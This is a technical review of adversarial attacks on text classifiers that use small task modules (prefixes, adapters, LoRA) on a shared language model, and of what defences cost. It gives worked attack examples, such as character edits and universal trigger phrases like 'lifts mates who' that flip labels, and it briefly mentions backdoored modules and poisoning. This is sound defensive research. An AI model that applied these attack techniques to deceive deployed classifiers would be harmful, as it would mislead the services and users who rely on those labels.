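# Defending language models against adversarial text when tasks are served by small modules on a shared model

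## Attacks on text classifiers, small task modules, and what a defence costs

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. With some further training, it can also classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative, news stories by topic, and messages as spam or not spam. The standard method was full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model and so produces a complete modified copy for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains only a small set of numbers, called the task module, and leaves the pretrained model, called the base model, unchanged. One base model can then serve many tasks, with a different module attached for each. This is called modular deployment.

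Both fully fine-tuned text classifiers and those that use a small module on a shared model are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are texts altered so that the model mislabels them although a human would still give them the original label. Researchers have proposed many defences, mostly for fully fine-tuned models. Yang and Liu (2022) observed in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* that most existing defences either change the model's architecture and weights or require maintaining a separate attack detector. Either approach loses part of the saving from using a small module. A defence for a modular deployment should therefore be judged on both how much robustness it adds and how much of that saving it preserves.

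### How two missing letters flip a label

Yang and Liu trained a small module on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with roughly 350 million parameters, to classify sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. The classifier correctly labelled the SST-2 sentence "one from the heart" as positive. An attack called TextBugger then removed two letters, producing "One from te hart", and the label changed to negative. In another of their examples, replacing an m in "remember" with a k changed the prediction from positive to negative.

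A typo that wouldn't change a reader's opinion of the review can change the classifier's label, because a language model processes text as vectors rather than letters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and each piece has its own vector, learned from the contexts in which it appeared. "Heart" and "hart" therefore enter the network as different vectors. GPT-2 medium passes these vectors through 24 layers, each of which mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. In Yang and Liu's set-up, the input is the review, followed by a fixed question that describes the task and then a marker. At the marker's position, the model outputs a probability for every word it could produce next, and these probabilities determine the predicted label. An edit anywhere in the review shifts the activations (the intermediate vectors) at that position, and the label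 changes from "positive" to "negative" if the shift is large enough to make "negative" more probable.

The attacker's work is mostly search. The attacker tries an edit, keeps it if it makes the right label less probable, and stops when the predicted label changes.

### What the attacks alter, and what the attacker needs

How well the search goes depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how the error would change if each input vector moved a little. If the attacker can only use a running service, they can submit texts and see the scores or labels it returns (a "black-box" attack). A blind attack alters the text without consulting any model. Yang and Liu describe five attacks in these terms, and Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, add TextFooler, which appears throughout the literature on defences.

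| Attack | What it alters | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Single words, replaced greedily | Output scores |
| TextFooler | Single words | Queries, no weights or gradients |
| TextBugger | Words and characters | Gradients (Yang and Liu) or queries only (Nguyen and Le) |
| VIPER | Characters, replaced by visually similar ones | None |
| SCPN | The whole sentence, by paraphrase | None |
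| UAT | Nothing in the text itself; puts the same tokens before every input | Gradients |

Because of the disagreement about TextBugger, two papers that both report "accuracy under TextBugger" may have tested against attacks of different strength. An attack that uses gradients has more information about the model than one that uses queries.

Word substitution attacks vary in how well they preserve a text's meaning. PWWS changed "so little entertainment" to "so picayune entertainment", and a negative review that had been classified correctly was then classified as positive. The same attack turned "a marvel like none you've seen" into "A wonder I none you've get", and Yang and Liu count the resulting negative prediction as an error. A human may still call that sentence positive, but this is a generous assumption, and experiments with automatic attacks rely on it thousands of times without anyone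 checking. Some of the errors in every experiment of this kind occur because the attack damaged the text's meaning.

Unlike the other attacks, universal adversarial triggers (UAT) require the attacker to search only once for a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when placed before almost any input. The attacker can then reuse it without further computation. Yang and Liu looked for a three-token trigger for each class. The words "lifts mates who" flipped the label from negative to positive when placed before "it's just filler" or "this is so bad". Adding "grades lame Invalid" before a glowing review flipped its label from positive to negative. They searched over the test set itself, which strongly favours the attacker. One of the PEFT methods described next also steers a model by putting something in front of the input.

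### Four kinds of task module

All PEFT methods solve the same problem. In the notation of *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, Θ stands for the fixed weights of the base model, Φ for the small trainable set, D for the task's data and L for the error on those data. Training then looks for

Φ* = argmin over Φ of L(D; Θ, Φ).

The methods differ in where they put Φ. Below, x is the input vector to some part of the network, h is the output vector, and W₀ is a fixed weight matrix of the base model.

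Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced adapters for text models. An adapter is a small network that squeezes a vector of width d down to a much smaller width m, applies a nonlinear function f, and expands the result again:

h ← h + U·f(D·h)

Here D and U are the trained matrices that do the squeezing and expanding. With its bias terms, one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer and initialized them near zero, so the network behaves almost like the base model at the start of training.

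Prefix-tuning, from Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, works through attention, the operation by which each position in a text collects information from other positions. Each position has a query, which the network compares with the keys K of the positions it can draw on; the better the match, the more of that position's value V flows in. Prefix-tuning places trained keys and values in front of the real ones, at every layer:

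h = attention(q, [Pₖ; K], [Pᵥ; V])

The vectors in Pₖ and Pᵥ do not correspond to actual words. Training them directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used an auxiliary network to generate them from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network and saved only the prefix.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trained correction to a weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built the correction as a product of two thin matrices:

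h = W₀x + BAx

The correction to W₀ is the product BA, scaled by a constant factor. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r very small. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and vectors of width 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough. Because BA has the same shape as W₀, an operator can add the correction to the weights before serving the task, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

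The most frugal of the four is *BitFit* (2021), which introduces no new matrices. It trains the bias terms that the network already has, together with the final classification layer:

h = W₀x + b, with only b trained

Biases make up 0.09% of the parameters of BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018 on which much of the early robustness work rests.

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the first three methods are closer relatives than they look. With a little algebra, the attention formula for a prefix becomes

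h ← (1 − λ(x))·h + λ(x)·Δh,

where h on the right is what attention would have produced without the prefix, Δh is a weighted mix of the trained values, and λ(x) is the share of attention that falls on the prefix. A prefix, like an adapter or a LoRA update, thus blends a learned correction into the base model's own activations, and computes that correction from the activations it receives. This bears on robustness. An altered text disturbs those activations first, and the module then calculates its correction from disturbed numbers. Nothing in the three formulas distinguishes a disturbed input from an ordinary one. BitFit's trained biases are the same constants whatever the text, which is no protection either.

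### What a shared base model saves

The storage for a prefix on GPT-2 medium is easy to work out. Take a prefix of 10 positions. The model has 24 layers, and each layer needs a key and a value for each position, both 1,024 numbers wide:

10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers.

At 4 bytes per number, this comes to 1,966,080 bytes, or about 1.9 MB (with 1,024 × 1,024 bytes to a megabyte). Yang and Liu report the same size for each of their saved prefixes, and 725 MB for a full copy of the model, which is about 380 times as large.

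The prefix is smaller relative to the model than that ratio suggests. Hu and colleagues put GPT-2 medium at 354.92 million parameters, so a 725 MB file can hold only about 2 bytes for each. At 4 bytes, the precision assumed for the prefix, a full copy would take about 1.4 GB. By parameter count, the prefix is 0.14% of the model, or roughly one part in 720. The figures to keep in mind are still 1.9 and 725 MB, the file sizes the experimenters had on disk.

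Storing a hundred fully fine-tuned models at 725 MB each takes 72.5 GB, while one base model with a hundred prefixes takes 915 MB. The gap is wider for larger models. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred LoRA-adapted versions of GPT-3 take 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. For GPT-2 medium, they tested a LoRA module of 0.35 million parameters, slightly smaller than the prefix above, and adapters of up to 11.09 million parameters, which would take about 44 MB at 4 bytes per parameter.

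Small modules perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. On nine tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, Houlsby and colleagues reached an average score of 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapters required storing 1.3 times the base model's parameters in total, compared with 9 times for full fine-tuning.

Small modules have advantages besides saving storage. Houlsby and colleagues had cloud services in mind, where customers bring new tasks one after another. Because the base weights are frozen, training a module for a new task cannot harm performance on older ones. Li and Liang pointed out that each user could have a prefix trained only on that user's data, and that the model can process inputs for several prefixes in one batch. Specialised serving systems have since made this practical for large numbers of LoRA modules. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters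 Generation* (2025) notes that the public supply of ready-made modules is growing. However, a downloaded module may carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that its maker planted during training.

Small task modules have drawbacks even without a defence. Adapters make the network deeper, and the extra steps have to run in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium took 19.8 milliseconds to process a single 128-token input without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with them, depending on the design. In large batches, adapters added only 2 or 3% to the time. A prefix takes up room in the sequence and trains slowly. Yang and Liu used 100 passes through the SST-2 training set for prefix tuning, compared with 9 for full fine-tuning.

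### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it labels correctly after a particular attack has altered the texts. Yang and Liu measured a clean accuracy of 92.48% for the prefix-tuned GPT-2 medium on SST-2, and 16.64% under the PWWS attack.

With two classes, random guessing gets about 50%. The attacked classifier does far worse because the attack searches for an edit that causes an error, and stops only when it finds one or runs out of edits to try. A classifier that outputs "positive" for everything would also score about 50% under PWWS or any other attack, since no edit can change its answer, and that is three times the trained classifier's score. Accuracy under attack therefore means little without clean accuracy next to it. The number of classes also matters, because chance is 50%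 on SST-2, but 33% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 25% on the news collection AG's News.

A subtler problem arises when a researcher attacks the undefended classifier, saves the altered texts, and then tests the defended classifier on them. The attack stops searching as soon as the undefended model misclassifies a text, so many of the saved texts lie only just on the wrong side of that model's boundary between the classes. Almost any change to the model moves the boundary a little, which puts some of these texts back on the right side. Even retraining the same classifier from a different random start would probably correct a few. The defended model can therefore do better on the saved texts just because it is different, without being harder to fool.

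In an invented example, an undefended model labels 920 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and an attack flips 750 of those, leaving an accuracy of 17%. Tested on the saved texts from this attack, the defended model labels 400 of the 750 correctly and still gets the other 170 right, so its accuracy is 57%. The attacker then starts again, querying the defended model, and finds new edits that flip 300 of those 570, which lowers its accuracy to 27%. The defence therefore improves accuracy by 10 points against the new attack, compared with 40 points on the saved texts.

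In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or runs the attack against the system with its defence in place. If a second model corrects the spelling before classification, the attacker must search for edits that survive the correction. If the system's answers are partly random, the attacker must average over repeated queries. The attacker must also search for a new universal trigger, because the old one was fitted to the undefended model. Blind attacks such as VIPER and SCPN are a partial exception. They alter text without consulting the model, so rerunning them against the defended system changes nothing of substance, although an attacker who knew the defence could choose a different kind of alteration. Even when a good adaptive attack fails, this shows only that one attacker did not break the defence. Certified defences aim to prove, for a given text, that no alteration within a stated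 limit can change the label.

Yang and Liu also note that papers usually test one attack at a time, whereas a deployed classifier receives clean and altered texts mixed together, with nothing to mark which is which. A defence tuned separately for each attack will therefore perform better in the paper's tests than in deployment.

### The five costs

Robustness is half of the comparison. The other half is price, and for a modular deployment five costs matter.

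Storage per task comes first because PEFT was designed to reduce it. The baseline is the 1.9 MB prefix. A defence that keeps one extra matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, at 4 bytes each, adds 4 MB, which is small compared with a full copy of the model but more than twice the size of the module it protects. The total also depends heavily on whether each task needs its own extra storage or the whole deployment shares it. A 400 MB detector shared by a hundred tasks adds 4 MB per task, while a hundred separate detectors of that size would take up more than half as much storage as a full copy of the model for each task.

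Yang and Liu needed 3.7 GPU minutes for each pass through SST-2's 6,920 training sentences, so training an ordinary prefix took about six hours. On SNLI, with 550,000 training examples, 25 passes took about 23 hours. Any defence that searches for a damaging alteration of every training text on every pass multiplies these times.

Some defences add computation to every input for as long as the classifier is in use. An undefended classifier runs the model once per text, while a defence that classifies fifty altered copies of each text and takes a vote runs it fifty times. A slowdown that may be tolerable in training, which happens only once, may be ruinous when it applies to every input, and for a busy service the extra computation can easily become the largest expense.

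If a defence adjusts the base weights for one task, that task can no longer share the base model and needs its own 725 MB copy. An operator could instead harden the base model once and use the new version for all tasks. That keeps storage low, but the existing modules were trained as corrections to the old weights and may not work with the new ones. If they don't, retraining a hundred prefixes at six hours each would take about 600 GPU hours.

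Finally, a defence may require the operator to retrain more often. A new task always requires a new module, and a new base model requires new modules for every task. Nguyen and Le object to training on attacked texts because each new type of attack calls for another round of training on the whole data set. Attackers therefore determine when this retraining is needed. It is one long job for a fully fine-tuned model, but a modular deployment needs a separate job for every task that the new attack threatens.

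## How robust small task modules are without a defence

Before adding a defence, an operator needs to know how robust the undefended module is, and whether it is less robust than the fully fine-tuned copy it replaced. A module could be more robust because training it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a few thousand film reviews cannot damage what the model learned from a far larger body of text. But it could also be less robust, because a module has little capacity to learn the task and may learn a fragile way of doing it. Published experiments give conflicting results, and they differ in so many respects that the conflict is hard to interpret.

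### A prefix and a full copy of GPT-2 medium

Yang and Liu made the most direct comparison. They trained one GPT-2 medium classifier on SST-2 with a 10-position prefix and another by full fine-tuning, then measured the accuracy of both under the same five attacks.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | Prefix (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.68 | 92.48 | −1.20 |
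| PWWS | 24.77 | 16.64 | −8.13 |
| VIPER | 4.61 | 1.92 | −2.69 |
| SCPN | 30.15 | 31.58 | +1.43 |
| TextBugger | 17.74 | 8.84 | −8.90 |
| UAT | 23.89 | 5.05 | −18.84 |

The prefix did worse than full fine-tuning against every attack except SCPN, where its lead was 26 sentences out of 1,821 and could easily be chance. Its lower clean accuracy explains very little of the gap, since under PWWS the prefix kept 18% of its clean accuracy while full fine-tuning kept 26%.

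The large gaps all come from attacks that consult a model. Under the blind attacks, VIPER and SCPN, the two classifiers are within three points of each other, although VIPER leaves both so close to zero that a larger gap was hardly possible. The prefix-tuned classifier may have more weak spots for a search to find but not be much more sensitive to arbitrary changes in the text.

The universal triggers produced the widest gap, possibly because of how a prefix works. A prefix influences the model only through the share of attention it receives. Trigger tokens that attract a lot of attention leave less for the prefix, which weakens the correction that makes the model a film review classifier. A fully fine-tuned model has its task knowledge spread through all its weights, so a trigger can't displace it in the same way. Yang and Liu found that trigger tokens dominated their measure of token importance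 in the prefix-tuned model, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it.

Full fine-tuning is also vulnerable. The PWWS attack cut the fully fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 93.68% to 24.77%, far below chance. Switching from a prefix to a full copy of the model would take 725 MB per task and recover about eight of the 76 points lost with the prefix.

### Adapters on BERT

Adapters gave the opposite result. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, attacked BERT-base classifiers on SST-2 with PWWS. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips, was lower when they had trained adapters than when they had trained the whole model. They show the difference in a plot but give no numbers for it.

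Before teaching the model to classify, they continued its pretraining on the task's texts by hiding words and training the model to fill them in. In the adapter version, only the adapters changed during this step. The plot compares the two versions after different amounts of this extra pretraining, so it is evidence about adapters trained this way.

The extra pretraining raised the adapters' scores on clean text. On SST-2, they rose from 91.97% to 92.78%, compared with 92.32% for full fine-tuning. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, they rose from 49.23 to 64.87, compared with 56.53 for full fine-tuning. An operator who trains adapters without this step can't assume that Han and colleagues' robustness result carries over.

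They also trained both versions from 10 random starts on RTE, a small data set on whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy varied widely between runs with full fine-tuning and much less with adapters. If robustness varies in the same way, one training run per method isn't enough to rank the methods, and Yang and Liu report a single score for each method and attack.

### LoRA and newer models

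The evidence that LoRA modules are more robust is secondhand. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) write in *Small Data, Big Noise* that LoRA resists textual noise and adversarial alterations better than full fine-tuning does. They cite Ajinkya More's 2025 master's thesis at Purdue University Fort Wayne, on how well PEFT methods withstand attacks on text, but don't name the models or attacks More used or repeat any of his numbers. Their report therefore doesn't show how much more robust LoRA is, which makes it weaker evidence than a table of results.

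Cohen and colleagues' measurements show how fragile undefended modules can be, but not whether full copies are better. They trained LoRA on DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft model, using 1,000 examples from BLESS, where the task is to name the relation between two words. Accuracy was 89.81% on clean inputs, 60.67% after a character was deleted and 56.82% after two characters were swapped, even though no attacker chose these errors. The inputs are only word pairs, so one typo does more damage here than it would in a film review. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted by intent, adapters, BitFit and LoRA all lost accuracy on questions with swapped words as the clean training set shrank.

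*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tests both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but on different models. The researchers fully fine-tuned seven BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models with up to 762 million parameters, and used LoRA for three larger models with 1.5 to 2.7 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B). The tasks were to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The attacks were TextFooler and A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to replace.

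Averaged over the three tasks, the attacks succeeded 40.5% to 49.2% of the time against the fully fine-tuned models and 49.5% to 55.9% of the time against the LoRA models. Every LoRA model therefore had a higher average than every fully fine-tuned one, though the closest two differ by only 0.3 points. The base models differed as well as the fine-tuning method, so either could explain the gap. The closest to a fair comparison is between GPT-2 large with full fine-tuning and GPT-2 XL with LoRA, which are from the same family, though XL is about twice the size. The attacks succeeded more often against the LoRA model on all three tasks, by 1.1 points on hate speech, 4.9 on gender bias and 9.7 on political bias. This is consistent with Yang and Liu's result and is evidence against the claim that Cohen and colleagues attribute to More.

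Robustness can also depend on when the attack happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the training data in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They found that LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less robust to untargeted poisoning.

### What differed between the experiments

| | Yang and Liu | Han and colleagues | Turbal and colleagues |
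|---|---|---|---|
| Module | Prefix | Adapter | LoRA |
| Same base model for both methods | Yes, GPT-2 medium | Yes, BERT-base | No |
| Task | SST-2 | SST-2 | Three kinds of bias detection |
| Attacks | PWWS, VIPER, SCPN, TextBugger, UAT | PWWS | TextFooler, A2T |
| Training | 100 passes for the prefix, 9 for the full model | Extra pretraining of varying length for both | Usually up to 6 passes over 600 examples |
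| Clean accuracy | 1.2 points lower for the prefix | Close on SST-2 | Varies with the model |
| More robust | Full fine-tuning, except under SCPN | Adapter | Full fine-tuning, on different models |

The attack can't explain why Yang and Liu's results conflict with those of Han and colleagues, because both teams ran PWWS on SST-2 with the same toolkit's default settings. The remaining possible explanations are the module, the base model and the training. The training looks especially suspect because Yang and Liu trained the prefix for eleven times as many passes through the data as the full model.

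In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly attacked a vision model while fine-tuning it on new image datasets. On Caltech256, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and adapters all followed this pattern, though accuracy under attack declined slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters. The stopping point therefore affected robustness more than the choice of which parameters to train.

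Results from images may not carry over to text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly in ways that have no equivalent for a word. Still, Yang and Liu saw a similar effect in adversarially trained prefixes, which generally resisted attacks within the sentence better after 20 passes than after 100, though with some loss of clean accuracy. Part of the ordinary prefix's disadvantage may therefore come from training for 100 passes. Testing this would require attacking the prefix at several points during training.

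### Frozen weights or difficult training

To explain their result, Han and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and so lets the model overfit the task's training texts. A small change in the input can then change the answer. Freezing the base model's weights keeps the general features it learned in pretraining.

If this is right, every module that leaves the base weights unchanged should benefit, and full fine-tuning should fall further behind the longer it runs. The prefix on GPT-2 medium clearly counts against the first prediction, since it changed no base weights and still did worse. The reasoning also has a gap, because frozen weights preserve whatever pretraining produced, including the different vectors for "heart" and "hart", so they protect the model only as far as its original features were robust.

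Turbal and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that freezing limits damage. They also trained each model on one kind of bias and then on another, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. The earlier training raised the attack success rate in about 80% of cases with full fine-tuning and 58% with LoRA. But the LoRA models were larger, and among the fully fine-tuned models, the larger ones were also generally less affected. Within the GPT-2 family, the pattern reverses. The rate rose in half of the cases for GPT-2 large with full fine-tuning and in three quarters for GPT-2 XL with LoRA.

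Yang and Liu blame the optimisation instead. A prefix has to learn the task with very few free parameters, so the error may rise and fall many times as those parameters vary, and training can get stuck in a poor solution. On this account, larger modules or better training methods should close the gap. The 100 passes fit this explanation, as does a result from Cohen and colleagues. Ordinary training had evidently left LoRA far short of what it could do, because adding adversarial training on a small part of Banking77 raised its clean accuracy by 23.6 points, compared with only 1.3 for full fine-tuning.

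The prefix did not look badly trained on SST-2. Its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower, but its accuracy under the universal triggers was nearly 19 points lower. Training must have found a solution that worked well on ordinary reviews and poorly on altered ones, and the difficulty of optimising a prefix doesn't by itself explain why.

Han and colleagues concluded the opposite, that a smaller set of parameters is easier to train, after seeing gradients shrink during training on RTE in full fine-tuning but not with adapters. The two views may be compatible because the modules are so different. Adapters of the kind they used add about 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million (about 3.6%), whereas the saved prefix has about half a million in a model three times as large. Adapters also barely change the base model at the start of training, while a prefix takes attention away from the text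 from the first step. Adapters may well be easy to train and prefixes hard, and "few parameters" may well be too broad a category to have a single effect on robustness.

Two more theoretical arguments fail to establish how robust small modules are from the number of parameters alone. *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, a 2025 paper comparing PEFT with full fine-tuning, argues that small modules should be less robust because their weight changes have a steeper distribution, and flatter distributions go with robustness. But the theory it draws on concerns how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their trained values, and the distribution of weight changes can be steep or flat regardless of how quickly the error grows.

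Li and colleagues argue in the other direction. They imagine an input with d weak clues to the right label, each with an average strength of η and random noise of variance 1. The frozen weights count each clue with weight 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. For 99% accuracy, they conclude, the clues need a strength of at least

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d).

A larger k would then let the model reach the same accuracy with weaker clues, which an attacker can overturn more easily. But the formula assumes that the noise in a clue's frozen contribution is independent of the noise in its added contribution, when both come from multiplying the same number. In full fine-tuning, where k = d, every weight doubles. This cannot change whether the total is positive or negative, so the predictions stay the same and the required strength is still 2.33/√d. The derivation therefore gives no reason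 to expect small modules to be more robust.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with fairly little compute. They would train prefixes, adapters and LoRA modules of several sizes on one base model, along with full copies of that model, and repeat each run from several random starts. They would then generate new attacks against each classifier and compare robustness at matched clean accuracy. If optimisation is the problem, robustness should improve as the modules grow. If freezing the weights helps, even the smallest modules should be more robust than the full copies, and the gap should widen as training continues.

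## Adversarial training of prefixes, adapters and LoRA modules

If ordinary training produces a classifier that works on clean reviews but fails on altered ones, an obvious remedy is to train on harder inputs. Each step of adversarial training looks for the small change to a training example that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to get the changed example right. This suits a modular deployment because it changes only how the operator trains the module. The finished module takes up no more storage than an ordinary one, the base model's weights stay the same, and classifying a text needs no extra computation. However, training the module can take much more computation.

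### The worst perturbation within a limit

Ordinary training minimises the error L on the training texts as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each text within a set distance:

min over Φ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(emb(x) + r, y; Θ, Φ) ]

Here x is a training text, y is its label, and emb(x) is the sequence of embedding vectors that represents the text at the network's input. The perturbation r is added to those vectors and has size at most ε. As before, Θ is the fixed base weights and Φ is the trainable module. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the defender.

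The perturbation is applied to the vectors because text, unlike an image, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is nothing between "heart" and "hart", for example, so a search over real texts has to try edits one by one. The vectors are numbers, so one gradient calculation shows how to move all of them at once in the direction that increases the error fastest. The drawback is that the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text. Training protects a region around each sentence, in the hope that real edits fall inside it.

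In the simplest version, which Cohen and colleagues use, one training step has five parts:

1. The model, with the module attached, processes the clean text, and the training program computes the error.
2. The program works backwards from the error to the embeddings and obtains the gradient g, which gives the effect on the error of a small increase in each number.
3. It builds the perturbation r = ε·sign(g), which moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the error.
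4. The model processes emb(x) + r, and the program computes the error again.
5. The program updates Φ to reduce this second error. Θ, including the embedding layer, stays the same.

Suppose a text's embedding had only three numbers, its gradient were (2, −1, 0.5), and ε were 0.1. The perturbation would be (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the error would rise by about 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. Random signs would raise the error as often as they lowered it. In a vector of 1,024 numbers, a random direction typically has only about 1/32 of its length along the gradient. Cohen and colleagues use this argument against NEFTune, a 2023 method that adds random noise to the embeddings.

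Yang and Liu search harder. They repeat the gradient step ten times for each batch of texts:

r ← Proj[ r + α·g/‖g‖₂ ]

Proj moves r back to the limit whenever a step takes it outside. With their settings, α = 1.25 and ε = 5, four steps in a straight line reach the limit, and the remaining six can move r along it to increase the loss further. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the model.

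### Methods built for full fine-tuning

Yang and Liu took this objective from a 2017 paper on text classification by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow. Two well-known methods from 2020 refined it for pretrained language models. FreeLB, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, reuses the computation from a multi-step search. Each step already runs the model forwards and backwards, so it can supply a gradient for the trainable parameters as well as for the embeddings. FreeLB adds up these parameter gradients over the whole search and then makes one update, according to *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* by Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026). SMART, by Jiang, He and colleagues, includes a consistency term, according to *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026). A consistency term penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between the clean and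 the perturbed input.

Both methods assumed full fine-tuning, in which training can adjust every weight in response to the perturbations. A module can't move the vectors for "heart" and "hart" closer together, because they belong to the frozen base model, so it has to cancel the difference in later layers. Freezing the embeddings does have one advantage, which is that training can't make a perturbation of fixed size matter less by enlarging them all. A fully fine-tuned model could in principle do this without becoming any harder to fool with real text.

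### Adversarial prefix-tuning on GPT-2 medium

Yang and Liu tried two limits on the perturbation. One lets each word's vector move by up to ε, and the other lets the concatenated vectors of the whole sentence move by up to ε in total. Two of their tables give the same pair of SST-2 results for 100 passes but swap the limits' labels, so it isn't clear which limit produced which result. Table cells below with two numbers give one result for each limit.

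| Training | Clean (%) | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefix, 100 passes | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Adversarial prefix, 100 passes | 93.57 / 93.74 | 30.64 / 30.53 | 7.25 / 8.18 | 35.42 / 33.11 | 25.04 / 27.51 | 4.88 / 8.95 |
| Adversarial prefix, 20 passes | 90.88 / 89.51 | 34.71 / 32.02 | 22.41 / 17.35 | 39.37 / 43.33 | 29.00 / 27.38 | 6.97 / 8.57 |
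| Ordinary full fine-tuning, 9 passes | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 30.15 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning, 3 passes | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 48.27 | 44.59 | 14.17 |

After 100 passes, adversarial training had nearly doubled the prefix's accuracy under PWWS and roughly tripled it under TextBugger. Clean accuracy went up by about a point. But 30% accuracy under attack is still far below chance, so the prefix remains easy to fool.

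Results on the other data sets were less encouraging. On AG's News, accuracy under PWWS rose from 43.00% to 50.91% with one limit and 49.97% with the other. On SNLI, the improvement was mostly in clean accuracy, which rose from 72.48% to 77.22% and 78.99%, while accuracy under PWWS rose only from 25.51% to 27.43% and 25.75%.

The method failed against universal triggers on SST-2. The adversarially trained prefix had an accuracy between 4.88% and 8.95%, little different from the ordinary prefix, and adversarial training cut the full model's accuracy from 23.89% to 14.17%. Yang and Liu suggest that the perturbations in training resemble edits within a sentence and so do little to prepare the model for triggers. The formula makes this plausible, because the perturbation r moves the vectors of words already in the text, whereas a trigger adds three new positions and shifts everything else to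 the right. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that training against embedding perturbations did not reliably help text-scoring models, such as those that rank documents for a search, when an attacker injected content.

Yang and Liu also tried a version with a KL-divergence term, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

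min over Φ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(clean) + β · max over r of KL(clean output ‖ perturbed output) ]

Adversarial training of the prefix with a KL term failed. With β = 4, accuracy on the SST-2 development set (held-out texts for monitoring training) was zero throughout 20 passes. With β = 1, it was zero for the first 15 passes, rose to about 27% at the 17th and was back at zero by the 19th. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the prefix never learned to make the model produce the words "positive" and "negative". Yang and Liu again blame the small number of trainable parameters. Because of this failure and the long training times, they did not test other variants of adversarial training. They say most of those variants also use a KL term. Adversarial training of small modules can be unstable even without a KL term. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) reports that accuracy collapsed in some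 cases when LoRA modules for image classifiers underwent plain multi-step adversarial training.

### Eleven passes for the price of one update

Training that runs a ten-step search before each update should take about eleven times as long as ordinary training. Yang and Liu report timings consistent with this on the two larger data sets. They don't explain why the slowdown was smaller on SST-2.

| Data set | Ordinary, GPU minutes per pass | Adversarial, GPU minutes per pass | Ratio | Passes | Whole adversarial run |
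|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.7 | 17.7 | 4.8 | 100 | 29.5 hours |
| AG's News | 19.7 | 223.0 | 11.3 | 25 | 93 hours |
| SNLI | 55.4 | 641.1 | 11.6 | 25 | 267 hours |

The SNLI run would take eleven days on a single GPU, and the resulting 1.9 MB module would be at most two points more accurate under PWWS attack.

Yang and Liu conclude that adversarial prefix-tuning is not competitive in practice. This seems right for SNLI but is less clear for SST-2, where twenty adversarial passes take 354 GPU minutes, slightly less than the 370 for a hundred ordinary ones. For about the same compute, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points and raises accuracy under PWWS by 15 to 18 points, with a similar gain under VIPER. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the classifier.

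With the same perturbation settings, adversarial training raised the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy under PWWS by nearly 24 points, compared with 14 for the prefix after 100 passes, and did not change the full model's clean accuracy. It widened full fine-tuning's lead over the prefix under PWWS from 8 points to about 18. Early stopping may explain some of this, since the full model had only three passes. But the prefix still trailed by 14 to 16 points when stopped at 20 passes, so stopping early doesn't close the gap. In this experiment, a module of half a million parameters could not learn as much from the perturbations as the full model did. Full fine-tuning still requires a separate 725 MB copy of the model for each task.

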